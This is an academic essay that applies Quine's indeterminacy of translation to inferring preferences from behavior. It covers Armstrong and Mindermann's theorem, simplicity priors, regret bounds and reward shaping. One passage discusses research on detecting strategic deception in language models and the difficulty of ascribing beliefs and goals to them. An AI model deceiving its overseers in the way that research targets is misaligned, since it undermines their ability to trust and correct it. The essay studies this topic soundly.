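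Quine's later standard for when theories are rivals raises a further difficulty. Someone who swaps the words "electron" and "proton" contradicts physics textbooks only in wording. To exclude such cases, as Bergström explains, Quine came to require that no sentence-by-sentence reinterpretation turn one theory into the other. But suppose two manuals translate the same foreign theory as A and as B. One can then reinterpret A as B by tracing each sentence of A back to the foreign sentence it came from and translating that sentence with the second manual. By the stricter standard, A and B were never rivals. A defender of Quine can answer that real manuals cannot be reversed this way, because they translate the same word differently in different contexts. If this reply fails, the theories that make the best case for underdetermination cannot both be translations of what one physicist says.

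Quine had partly conceded a similar point in 1960. He allowed that two translation manuals that fit all behavior may be equivalent as wholes and conflict only when we compare them sentence by sentence. He still thought the thesis worth stating because people suppose that each sentence has a meaning by itself.

He also narrowed the argument. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (Raatikainen 2005) quotes a 1979 remark in which Quine says he no longer likes the argument in cases where one of the two theories is the translator's own. He now thought that a translator should favor agreement with the speaker when she can get it, and so should ascribe her own physics to the speaker. The translator in the ether example would choose Einstein's theory. The argument would then apply only where she must choose between two theories she rejects.

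### Physicalism and "no fact of the matter"

The argument so far shows at most that the translator cannot tell which theory the physicist believes. To conclude that there is no fact of the matter, Quine needs physicalism. In his version, nothing happens, not even the flicker of a thought, "without some redistribution of microphysical states". Any real difference must therefore come with a physical difference, but no one has to translate psychology into the vocabulary of physics. Temperature is a simple example, since the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules determines how hot the gas is.

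Some grammatical sentences do not meet it. Quine, with the Korean War in mind, discussed the pair "If Caesar were in charge, he would use the atom bomb" and "If Caesar were in charge, he would use catapults". We have no reason to think that any physical fact makes one true and the other false, even though both sound like claims about Caesar.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine held that states of a person's nervous system make most statements about what that person believes true or false, even though nobody can describe those states in the terms of neurology. For other statements about belief, he thought no such state settles whether they are true. His example was a belief in the essential nobility of man, which may be impossible to distinguish from lip service.

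Taylor (2016), in *Quine on matters of fact*, reads Quine as holding that there is no fact of the matter between two translation manuals if and only if they are physically equivalent, meaning compatible with exactly the same distributions of physical states. If they are, no arrangement of particles anywhere, including in the speakers' heads, fits one manual and excludes the other. By contrast, there is a fact about how many birds were on the library roof in 1750, even if no record of it survives, because an arrangement of particles that makes up six birds excludes seven.

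Taylor argues that even if we grant every premise and step, Quine's arguments don't prove that translation has no fact of the matter and support only a weaker conclusion. He adds that this conception of a fact is in tension with Quine's physicalism. The arguments could fall short because Quine's premises about translation concern what speakers do and would do, and two translation manuals might both fit all of that behavior while one fits the speakers' brains better.

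Quine's answer, at least in outline, was to grant that every genuine difference between mental states has a physical mechanism behind it, but to deny that every difference we can describe in everyday talk about the mind has one. He also granted that a bilingual may carry a translation manual of sorts in his nerves. But a second bilingual could carry a conflicting manual and speak each language exactly as the first does, differing only in how he translates between them. A scan would then show which manual each man uses, and Quine saw no reason to call either manual the correct one.

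### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought Quine had made far too much of the ordinary fact that any body of data fits more than one theory, in linguistics as in physics. Nobody concludes from this that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees, so Chomsky saw no reason to conclude it about meanings. McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, makes the same objection with a stranger example. Space could logically be Einsteinian whenever we test it and Newtonian the rest of the time. Our observations do not exclude this, but it would be absurd to infer that space itself is indeterminate between the two.

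Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. He agreed that behavior underdetermines translation just as observation underdetermines physics, but he claimed that translation has an additional freedom, which withstands even "the whole truth about nature". Suppose we adopt Einstein's theory and so settle every question of physics, including whether anything is truly at rest. That still doesn't settle what a foreign physicist believes about rest.

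This answers the charge that the thesis is *only* underdetermination. It does not yet show that the thesis is true, because Chomsky can ask whether the whole truth about nature includes linguistics. If it does, then adopting a total theory means adopting some account of what the physicist's words mean, which settles that question along with the others. We chose A over B without decisive evidence and then treated A as true, and Chomsky can ask why we shouldn't do the same with a translation manual.

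In *Translation and Meaning*, Quine had considered a comparison of this kind between theories and translation manuals. He said that we always judge truth from within some theory, and that this dependence does little harm because we seldom change the theory. In translation, however, we ask what a foreigner meant before we have adopted any manual, and two equally good manuals can give opposite answers. But this is a difference in how firmly habit fixes our choices, and a strong tradition of translation could remove it. To say that a manual adds nothing to the truth about nature, Quine has to rely on physicalism and on the claim that the physical facts do not favor one manual.

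Quine's contrast between physics and translation is also less steady than the reply suggests, because he went back and forth on whether an equally good rival to our physics would be false or also true. If the rival is also true, our choice of physics begins to look as free as our choice of translation manual. If it is false, truth in physics goes beyond anything observation could reveal, and a critic may ask why the same could not hold for truth about meaning.

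### Kirk's dilemma

Robert Kirk argued in 1986 that the argument from above either relies on the argument from below or fails, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. His dilemma depends on two ways of reading the step that links translation to observation sentences.

This step may mean that matching observation sentences is the only *evidence* a translator has. The evidence then leaves open whether the physicist believes A or B, but there could still be a fact about it. Or the step may mean that these matches are all the *facts* there are about translation, and that they don't single out one manual. Indeterminacy then follows immediately, but the argument doesn't use theories A and B, and someone who doubted the conclusion would have no reason to accept the premise. Quine might support the premise with the inscrutability of reference, but then he no longer has an independent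 argument.

Kirk seems right that the example from physics supports Quine's argument less than Quine claimed. Quine's own account of the evidence weakens the example further. Raatikainen quotes him as insisting that a translator may use any observable behavior, including blushing, stammering, running away, and a people's customs and rites, which goes well beyond matched observation sentences. Even though A and B make the same predictions about rods and clocks, people who believe A might not blush, argue and teach their students in the same way as people who believe B.

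Raatikainen concludes that Quine's main reasons came from how people learn a language. A child has no innate language and no telepathy, so she learns what sentences mean from what others do and say in circumstances that everyone can observe. Whatever she learns in this way is all there is to meaning. If conflicting manuals fit all of it, nothing else can make one of them correct. This version of the argument doesn't depend on theories A and B or on physicalism, which Quine declared irrelevant to the thesis late in life. It still depends on there being conflicting manuals, which Quine offered only as a plausible conjecture.

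Raatikainen argues against the assumption that meaning contains only what speakers learn. Two communities ignorant of chemistry could use the word "water" in the same way for two different liquids that look and taste alike. Their dispositions to use the word would match, yet it would seem a mistake to translate one community's "water" by the other's, because the words apply to different substances. If so, speakers' surroundings help determine meaning, regardless of what the speakers know about them. This leaves less room for indeterminacy, though Raatikainen accepts that it does not disprove it.

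### A verdict on the debate

Martin and Smith (1974), in *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy*, joked that the strongest evidence for the indeterminacy of translation might be the number of different interpretations of Quine. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, wrote that most discussion of the thesis rested on misunderstandings, that nobody had stated it satisfactorily, and that there was no good argument for or against it.

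One difficulty is saying what makes a translation manual correct. Quine sometimes suggested that a good manual is one that makes conversation and negotiation go smoothly. Bostrom imagines a computer program that translates German perfectly, except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be very useful, because anyone could delete the extra words, but every translation it gives is wrong, so usefulness can't be what makes a manual correct. Bostrom proposes that rival manuals must differ in *truth conditions*, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true.

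Bostrom also argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and he thinks the degree is probably low. This is reasonable, because Quine himself held that the more directly a sentence depends on what speakers can observe, the less its translations can diverge. The best candidates for wide divergence are sentences that few people ever utter.

### The same argument about preferences

Suppose someone wants to show that there is no fact of the matter about whether Nora likes cake and chooses well or dislikes it and chooses badly. An argument modeled on Quine's would need these premises:

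1. Nora's choices bear on her reward function only in combination with a planner, and with some account of what she expects each choice to lead to.
2. At least two combinations fit everything she would do in any possible situation.
3. The reward functions in these combinations differ in what they imply that she wants, and are not the same wants in another notation.
4. No fact other than her behavior, including any fact about her brain, makes one combination correct.
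5. If all the physical facts leave a question open, the question has no right answer.

The premise that rival interpretations exist is better supported for rewards than for translation. Quine conjectured that conflicting translation manuals could fit all behavior, while Armstrong and Mindermann proved the corresponding result for rewards and planners, provided that we assume nothing about the planner.

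The premise that only behavior counts is much weaker. Quine's best argument for it was that people learn the meanings of words from one another, in public. Raatikainen observes that this argument apparently assumes nothing about behaviorism regarding beliefs and desires, and it is hard to see how one would extend it to them. A newborn, for example, wants milk before she has learned anything from what other people do.

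## The view that preferences have no fact of the matter either

If Quine was right that two conflicting translations can be equally correct, the same might hold for two conflicting accounts of what someone wants. On this view, there are facts about what Nora does, such as eating cake every evening, and about what she would do in any other situation. But there is no further fact about whether she wants the cake, or wants fruit and keeps failing to choose it.

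### From manuals to decompositions

The parts of the two problems correspond like this:

| Translation | Reward inference |
|---|---|
| Everything a speaker would assent to or dissent from | The full policy, which covers what an agent would do in every state |
| A translation manual | A decomposition, which consists of a planner and a reward function |
| The manual accounts for all the assent and dissent | The planner, applied to the reward function, gives the policy |
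| A change in one translation, offset by changes in others | A change in the reward function, offset by a change in the planner |

Most of the argument depends on the last row. A linguist who took "gavagai" to refer to rabbit parts could still make her manual fit what the speakers say by retranslating "is the same as". Similarly, an observer who decides that Nora wants fruit can still make his account fit her behavior by adding that she has a weakness for cake.

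Quine's rabbit-fly example is an even closer match. The speakers' assent depends on both what "gavagai" means and what they know about flies, but the linguist observes only the assent. Similarly, Nora's policy depends on both a reward function and a planner, but the observer sees only the policy.

That policy includes what Nora says. If she would tell a friend "I wish I ate more fruit", saying so is one of her actions, and every acceptable decomposition has to produce it.

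*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) treats Quine's indeterminacy of translation as "non-identifiability", in which the same observations support different interpretations. This description fits both columns of the table. Non-identifiability is only a statistical term for underdetermination, so it applies equally to the birds on the library roof in 1750, where there was a fact that nobody can now recover.

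### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state and how each action would change her situation, so he can learn nothing more by watching her. The state can include her whole history, which allows for memory and habit. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a planner can be any rule that assigns a policy to each reward function.

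Under these conditions they prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For the proof, let $p$ be the planner that responds to every reward function with $\pi$. Then $p$ responds to $R$ with $\pi$.

The second half of the theorem is even easier. Any planner that can produce a given policy does so under some reward function. Nora's behavior therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never produce it, such as one that picks fruit whatever the rewards are.

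The result doesn't depend on using a planner that ignores a person's wants, which may look like a cheat. For any reward function, we can define a planner that produces Nora's policy for that function and the best policy for every other one. This planner is perfectly rational for almost every reward function. Nothing Nora does could count against it, because her behavior shows only what she does with the wants she has, while the planner also covers what she would do if she wanted other things.

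Watching an agent in enough different environments removes most of the ambiguity if the agent is fully rational. It doesn't remove this ambiguity.

### Five accounts of one slice of cake

Consider a single evening when Nora can have cake or fruit, and she takes the cake. Here are five decompositions that fit her choice, with rewards rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

| Account of Nora | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How the planner chooses | Best for her |
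|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Cake |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards | Either |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Fruit |
| Biased | 0.6 | 1 | Adds 0.5 for immediate pleasure, then takes the higher total | Fruit |
| Biased, reversed | −0.6 | −1 | Reverses both rewards, then does the same as the biased planner | Cake |

On the biased account, which is the kind a friend might give, fruit would be better for Nora but the cake is more tempting at the time. The extra 0.5 raises the cake's score to 1.1, against 1 for fruit.

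Armstrong and Mindermann call the greedy, indifferent and anti-greedy decompositions degenerate, and show how to construct them for any policy. The greedy decomposition assigns a reward of 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, nobody ever makes a mistake. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a friend who gets drunk and knocks over a dresser, which must have been part of a plan if the friend is always rational.

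The indifferent decomposition has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that simply contains the policy. The anti-greedy one comes from a general trick. For any planner $p$, define its negative, $-p$, as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what $p$ would do. If we reverse the rewards as well, the two reversals cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

So every decomposition, including the reasonable ones, has a counterpart with exactly opposite rewards that fits the same behavior. In the reversed version of the biased account, Nora tries to do what is worst for her, but her weakness for immediate pleasure gets in the way and she ends up with the better option.

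### What a mistaken reward can cost

A kitchen robot meant to serve Nora well has to pick one of these accounts or hedge between them. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy. If Nora's rewards are those in the biased account and the robot serves cake, the regret is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

With rewards between −1 and 1, the greatest possible regret for one evening is 2, which the robot has if it serves cake when cake is worth −1 to Nora and fruit is worth 1. If it tosses a fair coin instead, its expected reward is 0 and the best possible is 1, so its expected regret is 1. The same is true if the rewards are reversed. Any other mix makes the worst case worse, because the robot then serves one of the two more than half the time, and that may be the one she hates.

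This is an instance of a general bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on learning from corrupted rewards. If we write $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$, then for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

Whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible regret. The proof applies the reversal trick to the reward function $R$ with the largest gap, $M$, between the best and worst policies. Under $R$, the robot's regret is the gap between the best policy's result and its own. Under $-R$, the best and worst policies change places, so its regret is the gap between its own result and the worst policy's. The two regrets add up to $M$, so at least one is $M/2$ or more.

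The bound covers only the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a large loss is likely. A robot with good reason to dismiss the reversed rewards could do far better, but behavior alone doesn't provide that reason.

### Can simplicity settle the choice?

Results like this are common in machine learning, where they are called "no free lunch" theorems. Without any assumptions, no method of learning from data is better than any other. Researchers usually get around this by preferring simpler hypotheses, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule does not help in working out what someone wants. They prove part of this claim and conjecture the rest.

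They measure the complexity of a decomposition by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Take the simplest decomposition of Nora's policy, whatever it is. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the rewards", turns it into the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into one of the degenerate decompositions, for example by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. So each degenerate decomposition is at most slightly longer than the simplest one. If $K$ stands for program length, $(p,R)$ for the simplest decomposition and $(p_\pi, 0)$ for the indifferent one, then

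$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the extra instructions. The same inequality holds for the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions. It also holds between any decomposition and its reversed counterpart, because two minus signs take little space.

All this assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which they define as one in which $c$ is small. The condition matters because someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for a friend's account of Nora and every other account takes pages. Which languages are reasonable is an old open question, but in ordinary ones the instructions are certainly short, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison.

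Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we also count running time, the greedy decomposition is penalized, because the planner has to run the policy once for every available action to find out which one earns the 1. But a planner that can read the reward function's program can avoid this by running the policy only once. If we ask only for a simple reward function, the simplest is zero everywhere, and if we ask only for a simple planner, few are simpler than the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate decompositions, but it allows mixtures of them, such as a Nora who is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

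For the remaining step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable decomposition is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would steer us away from it. They use "reasonable" to mean in agreement with human judgments about rationality, which they don't try to define precisely, because a precise definition would probably already solve the problem. They give three reasons for the conjecture. First, a reasonable account has to state the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgments of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle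 was rational after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method of inferring what people want from their behavior for a very long time without finding one.

These considerations show that the reasonable decomposition is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the alternatives. Nora's policy is also very complicated, and the proof does not rule out that the reasonable decomposition is its shortest description. This may be the case if her brain works roughly by weighing what she wants and then making systematic mistakes. The degenerate decompositions would then have to contain the reasonable one, so each would be slightly longer.

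The argument may also prove too much. An account of the universe consists of laws and starting conditions, and one could propose an account in which the universe starts from nothing and its only law is a list of everything that ever happens. Physicists don't give up on simplicity because such accounts are possible.

Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the two fields with another example, a theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever favor this theory over general relativity or the reverse, and physicists could use either for predictions, so the choice makes no practical difference. But if two reward functions predict the same behavior, a machine that maximizes the wrong one may do great harm. This is a good reason to care more about the choice between rewards, but not to think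 that simplicity is a worse guide to it.

The reversed decomposition is harder for a defender of simplicity to deal with, because the proof doesn't establish which of the two accounts is longer. The usual way of favoring simple hypotheses halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional binary digit in its program, so the reversed account would be about a thousand times less likely if its program were only ten digits longer. But a program that looks for the smallest number isn't longer than one that looks for the largest, so an arbitrary feature of the programming language may determine whether Nora is interpreted as seeking reward or avoiding it.

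### Rivals that come too easily

Quine never produced two complete translation manuals that conflict over whole sentences, and Bostrom observed in 1995 that philosophers were still waiting for a full-scale example or a proof that there must be one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof takes one line because their theorem allows a planner to be any function at all. Quine placed more limits on a translator, whom he expected to avoid ascribing absurd beliefs to the speakers and to avoid a grammar too complicated for the speakers to have learned.

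The philosopher Gerald Massey constructed rival manuals for a simplified, artificial language, and one of them closely resembles the sign-reversed decomposition. As Jackman (2000) describes it in *Indeterminacy and Assertion*, this manual translates each sentence as its negation, so that "All rabbits are vegetarians" becomes "Some rabbits are non-vegetarians", and it treats every assertion as a denial. A speaker who seems to be asserting that all rabbits are vegetarians is then denying that some are not, which comes to the same thing.

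Massey gave the example of a friend of the philosopher John Searle who thought that "hoi polloi", the Greek phrase for the common people, meant the elite. The friend also thought that people generally used it ironically, so neither he nor anyone he talked to noticed the mistake.

Massey's manuals remain controversial. *Massey and Kirk on the Indeterminacy of Translation* (Hitchcock 1992) defends them against Robert Kirk's objections, and *Metasemantic Relationism* (Yalcin 2021) explores the idea that English could be described either way. Bostrom thinks the manuals are correct only in the sense that "dropped objects fall upwards" would be correct if "upwards" meant downwards.

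Jackman makes a related objection with a chess example. Every move two chess players make fits the description that they are playing "anti-chess", a game won by the player who gets checkmated, and that both are trying to lose. Jackman doubts that this is a different account of what they are doing, because winning is just whatever players of a game try to do. If a whole society tried to do what it called "losing", we should conclude that its word "losing" means winning.

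The same objection applies to the anti-greedy Nora. The word "want" gets its meaning from the connection between wanting and pursuing, and an account on which she always pursues what she wants least removes that connection. So the anti-greedy account is arguably the greedy one in misleading notation, and the two do not conflict, so no fact is needed to decide between them.

But Jackman grants that a player can lose on purpose, for example to avoid the embarrassment of beating his boss. This makes sense because people generally try to win. Likewise, it makes sense to say Nora prefers fruit but gives in to cake, as long as she generally pursues what she wants. The greedy account and the biased one therefore do conflict, and acting on them would lead to different choices of dinner.

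The strongest case for the no-fact view should rely on pairs in which both planners resemble something that real people do. A reader of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two examples. A machine might conclude that a coffee drinker would rather not drink coffee and drinks it only because she can't wake up without it. Or it might conclude that people who have never tried heroin really want it, because they would act as if they did after trying it, and that they are mistaken to avoid it. Each conclusion can fit all of a person's behavior if the machine adopts a suitable model of her irrationality.

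The rivals are now real rivals, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they exist. It shows that some planner makes the heroin account fit everything a person would ever do and say, but not that a psychologically believable planner does. Anyone who insists on believable planners for a whole life therefore has no proof that two conflicting accounts will both fit, and is again in something like Quine's position.

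### From "we cannot tell" to "there is no fact"

Armstrong and Mindermann write of "the true decomposition" and argue that simplicity cannot distinguish it from others. They do not claim that there is no fact about what people want. Armstrong had been blunter in a 2017 post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, which opens "Humans have no values… nor do any agent," though the next sentence makes an exception for anyone willing to make strong assumptions about how rational humans are.

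The two authors compare their theorem to the gap between *is* and *ought*, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume described in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that no set of statements about how things are implies a statement about how they ought to be without some further assumption. In their comparison, behavior is the *is* and the reward function is the *ought*. They also express the point as a formula. The probability of observing policy $\pi$ from someone with reward function $R$ is

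$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and it has no value until we supply $P(p)$, the probability of each planner before we have observed anything.

Hume's gap is a gap in reasoning, though, so someone can accept it and still believe in objective moral facts, as long as she grants that we can't deduce them from descriptions alone. Someone who believes in facts about wants can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in the same way. To conclude that there is no fact about what someone wants, one needs both Quine's physicalism, on which any real difference comes with a physical difference, and the claim that the physical facts, including those about Nora's brain, favor neither account.

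One argument for that claim is that ascribing wants to a person does not describe anything inside them. Armstrong suggests something close to this in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. People often ascribe beliefs and wants to predict what others will do, but Armstrong is interested in finding out what people prefer in order to satisfy it. On this view, saying that Nora wants fruit is more like adopting a policy toward her than reporting a measurement. This closely resembles Quine's view that to say what "gavagai" refers to is to adopt a translation manual.

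A predictive account of belief can also lead to the no-fact view. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as having that belief. They note that several descriptions may be equally good, with no "ground truth" about which one is right. If a man says that he left his keycard at home, there may be no answer to whether he believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom, or on some flat surface. They describe this as a residual "indeterminacy of translation" between one set of beliefs and another.

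The keycard is a mild case, because all the candidate beliefs agree that it is at home. Smith and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for language models than for animals. We can safely assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight and mate, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. They still think strategic deception is identifiable in principle, which would make no sense if all ascriptions of goals were equally good. Their position suggests that indeterminacy comes in degrees, as Bostrom argued for translation. There may be no fact about whether Nora wants cake or something sweet, and still be a fact that she doesn't want to be ill.

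Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They criticize a measure on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its moves. They ask whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They also imagine a maze in which every path leads to a black hole, so a mouse that wants to reach it behaves just like one that wanders at random. They conclude that such a measure reflects only how well a formal model fits a system and cannot be objective. But they also warn that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent, which limits how far their argument supports the no-fact view.

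Researchers who work on reward inference mostly respond to the theorem by adding assumptions or making weaker claims. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behavior alone leaves rewards underdetermined, and proposes learning how behavior reflects rewards from tasks where the rewards are already known. This works only if we are right about people's rewards on those tasks, and the theorem gives us no way to establish that from behavior. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that a person gets better over time, which is weaker than the usual assumption that she already acts almost optimally. They prove that some methods can then learn her rewards, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) is more cautious and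 does not treat the reward it learns as an identifiable "ground-truth reward". A scientist can be this cautious because she thinks there is no true reward or because she thinks her data can't reveal it, so this research does not favor either view.

If there is no fact about what a person wants, then in some cases there is also no fact about whether she was given something she wants or had it forced on her. Many people will find this hard to accept. Suppose a company uses drugs, brain surgery or very effective advertising to make Nora eat nothing but its cake. Armstrong and Mindermann show that several decompositions fit such a case. On one, Nora was rational all along and her wants now include the company's cake. On another, she still wants what she wanted before, and the company has taken control of what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that someone overrides a person's wants when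 he puts her in a situation where her own behavior leads to high regret. But regret depends on the reward function, so the company overrode Nora's wants on the second account and did not on the first. On the no-fact view, there is no fact about which account is right.

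## The view that rival reward functions are only different scales

Donald Davidson accepted that rival interpretations of a speaker can fit all the evidence, but he thought this was harmless because they record the same facts in different terms. Water freezes at 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit, and both numbers describe the same temperature. If rival reward functions differ only in this way, there are facts about what Nora wants, and no single reward function is the only correct way to record them.

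### Davidson's comparison with temperature

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that there are facts about meaning despite indeterminacy. More than one theory can describe the stable overall pattern in a speaker's behavior. An interpreter has to choose one and keep to it, just as someone comparing two temperatures has to read both on the same scale.

*Measuring the Mental* explains that Davidson used the comparison to extend Quine's thesis from translation to the interpretation of all human behavior, and so to all mental states. That would include wants.

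The comparison suits the scheme on which "Rome" refers to a stretch of sea, because every sentence keeps its truth value. Davidson also applied it to a harder case, in which a sentence's truth value depends on the interpretation. Suppose a woman calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can decide that she means green by "blue" and has a true belief about emeralds, or that she means blue and has a false belief. Davidson thought that nothing in the world favors either interpretation, and that an interpreter can use whichever he likes if he is consistent.

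*On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) separates indeterminacy about reference from indeterminacy about truth and asks whether both have an equivalent in measurement. A change in truth value is not a problem in itself, since "It is 30 degrees outside" can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit. But Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, reports an objection by Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig to Davidson's view that two theories capture the facts equally well if all the evidence confirms them equally well. They object that an interpreter must then treat some sentences of his own language as equivalent when he knows that they are not. "She believes that emeralds are green" and "She believes that emeralds are blue" already mean different things in English, whereas the number 30 doesn't describe the weather until someone picks a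 scale.

Reward functions consist of numbers, so in this respect the comparison to scales fits them better than it fits sentences. A reward of 3 for cake means nothing until we know the other rewards. So it makes sense to ask which changes to the numbers preserve all the information they record.

### Representational and experimental ambiguity

We can set aside the trades between rewards and planners by assuming for now that Nora is rational, or that she departs from rationality only through random noise of a known kind. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), divided the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational ambiguity* is the freedom to add a constant to every reward or multiply every reward by a positive number. *Experimental ambiguity* arises because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments.

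Representational ambiguity closely resembles a change of temperature scale. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32. If we do the same to Nora's taste-only rewards, cake goes from 3 to 37.4 and fruit from 1 to 33.8, but cake every evening is still best.

Even these changes are harmless only under certain conditions. Adding a constant can matter if an agent's choices affect how long a task lasts. For example, a man who loses 1 point with every step will take the shortest way home. If we add 2 points to the reward for each step, he gains 1 point per step and has a reason never to arrive.

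Rescaling the rewards doesn't change what a perfectly rational agent chooses, but it does change how often a noisy agent picks the better option. Under the usual model of noise, Nora picks the better of two options 73 percent of the time if it is better by 1, and 88 percent of the time if it is better by 2. Doubling all her rewards therefore makes her choices more consistent, unless we also double the noise. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note that we can't separate the scale of the rewards from the amount of noise by observing behavior, so they fix the noise by convention.

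*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates experimental ambiguity with an agent that moves from place A to place B. The agent may like B or dislike A. An observer could find out which by offering it a choice between A and a third place, C. If the agent only dislikes A, it will go to C, and if it only likes B, it will have no preference.

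### Two rewards for one hallway

Suppose Nora is in a hallway with two buttons. The left button lets her into a lit room and the right button into a dark one. In either room she can only leave, which ends the episode. She knows how the buttons work. Rewards are not discounted, so a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

Nora presses the left button. One observer concludes that she likes pressing it and gives that action a reward of 1 (the *button reward*). Another concludes that she likes light and gives her a reward of 1 for being in the lit room (the *room reward*). All other rewards are 0. Under both reward functions, going left earns a total of 1 and going right earns 0. If Nora's choices are noisy, she presses left 73 percent of the time under either one, so the observers can't tell which is right by watching her in this hallway, however long they watch.

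The two reward functions are related by *potential shaping*. To shape a reward function, we attach a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to a new state $s'$, we add the potential of the new state and subtract the potential of the old one. With a discount factor $\beta$, the new reward is

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

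The reward here can depend on the state the agent reaches as well as on the action. In the hallway $\beta$ is 1. The button reward turns into the room reward if the lit room has a potential of −1 and everything else has a potential of 0. The reward for pressing left becomes 1 + (−1) − 0 = 0, the reward for leaving the lit room becomes 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1, and the rewards on the right-hand route stay at 0.

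The shaping subtracts 1 from Nora's reward when she enters the lit room and adds it back when she leaves. On a longer path, the potential she gains on entering each state cancels when she leaves it. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain, and these don't depend on her choices. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is also a case of shaping. In Nora's case, with $\beta = 0.9$, a potential of −320 on every state adds 32 to every reward.

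Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the resemblance to temperature exact. An agent's preferences among gambles over whole paths stay the same if we multiply every path's total reward by a positive number and add a constant. For the individual rewards, this means rescaling them and shaping them with a potential that is equal at all starting states. This shaping can change the rewards at individual steps, but it adds the same constant to every path's total and so moves only the zero point.

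### What behavior fixes

A *softly optimal* agent maximizes its total reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, which leads to the noisy choices that maximum causal entropy IRL assumes. A theorem describes exactly what the behavior of such agents leaves open. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states it for discounted tasks that never end. Two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ give the same softly optimal policy if and only if some potential $\Phi$ satisfies

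$$r_2(s,a) = r_1(s,a) + \beta\,E[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$$

for every state and action. The expectation averages over the states that the action might lead to.

One direction of the proof is short. Shaping adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, to the long-run value of every action in a state. The agent's action probabilities depend only on the differences between those values, so they stay the same.

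For the other direction, suppose the two reward functions give the same probabilities. The differences in value between actions must then be the same too. So the value of an action under $r_1$, minus its value under $r_2$, is the same for every action in a state. Call this amount $\Phi(s)$. An action's reward is its long-run value minus the discounted value of the state that follows, so

$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \beta\,E[\Phi(s') \mid s,a],$$

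which is the same formula rearranged. The potential of a state is therefore how much more the state is worth under $r_1$ than under $r_2$. The lit room is worth 0 under the button reward and 1 under the room reward, which gives the potential of −1.

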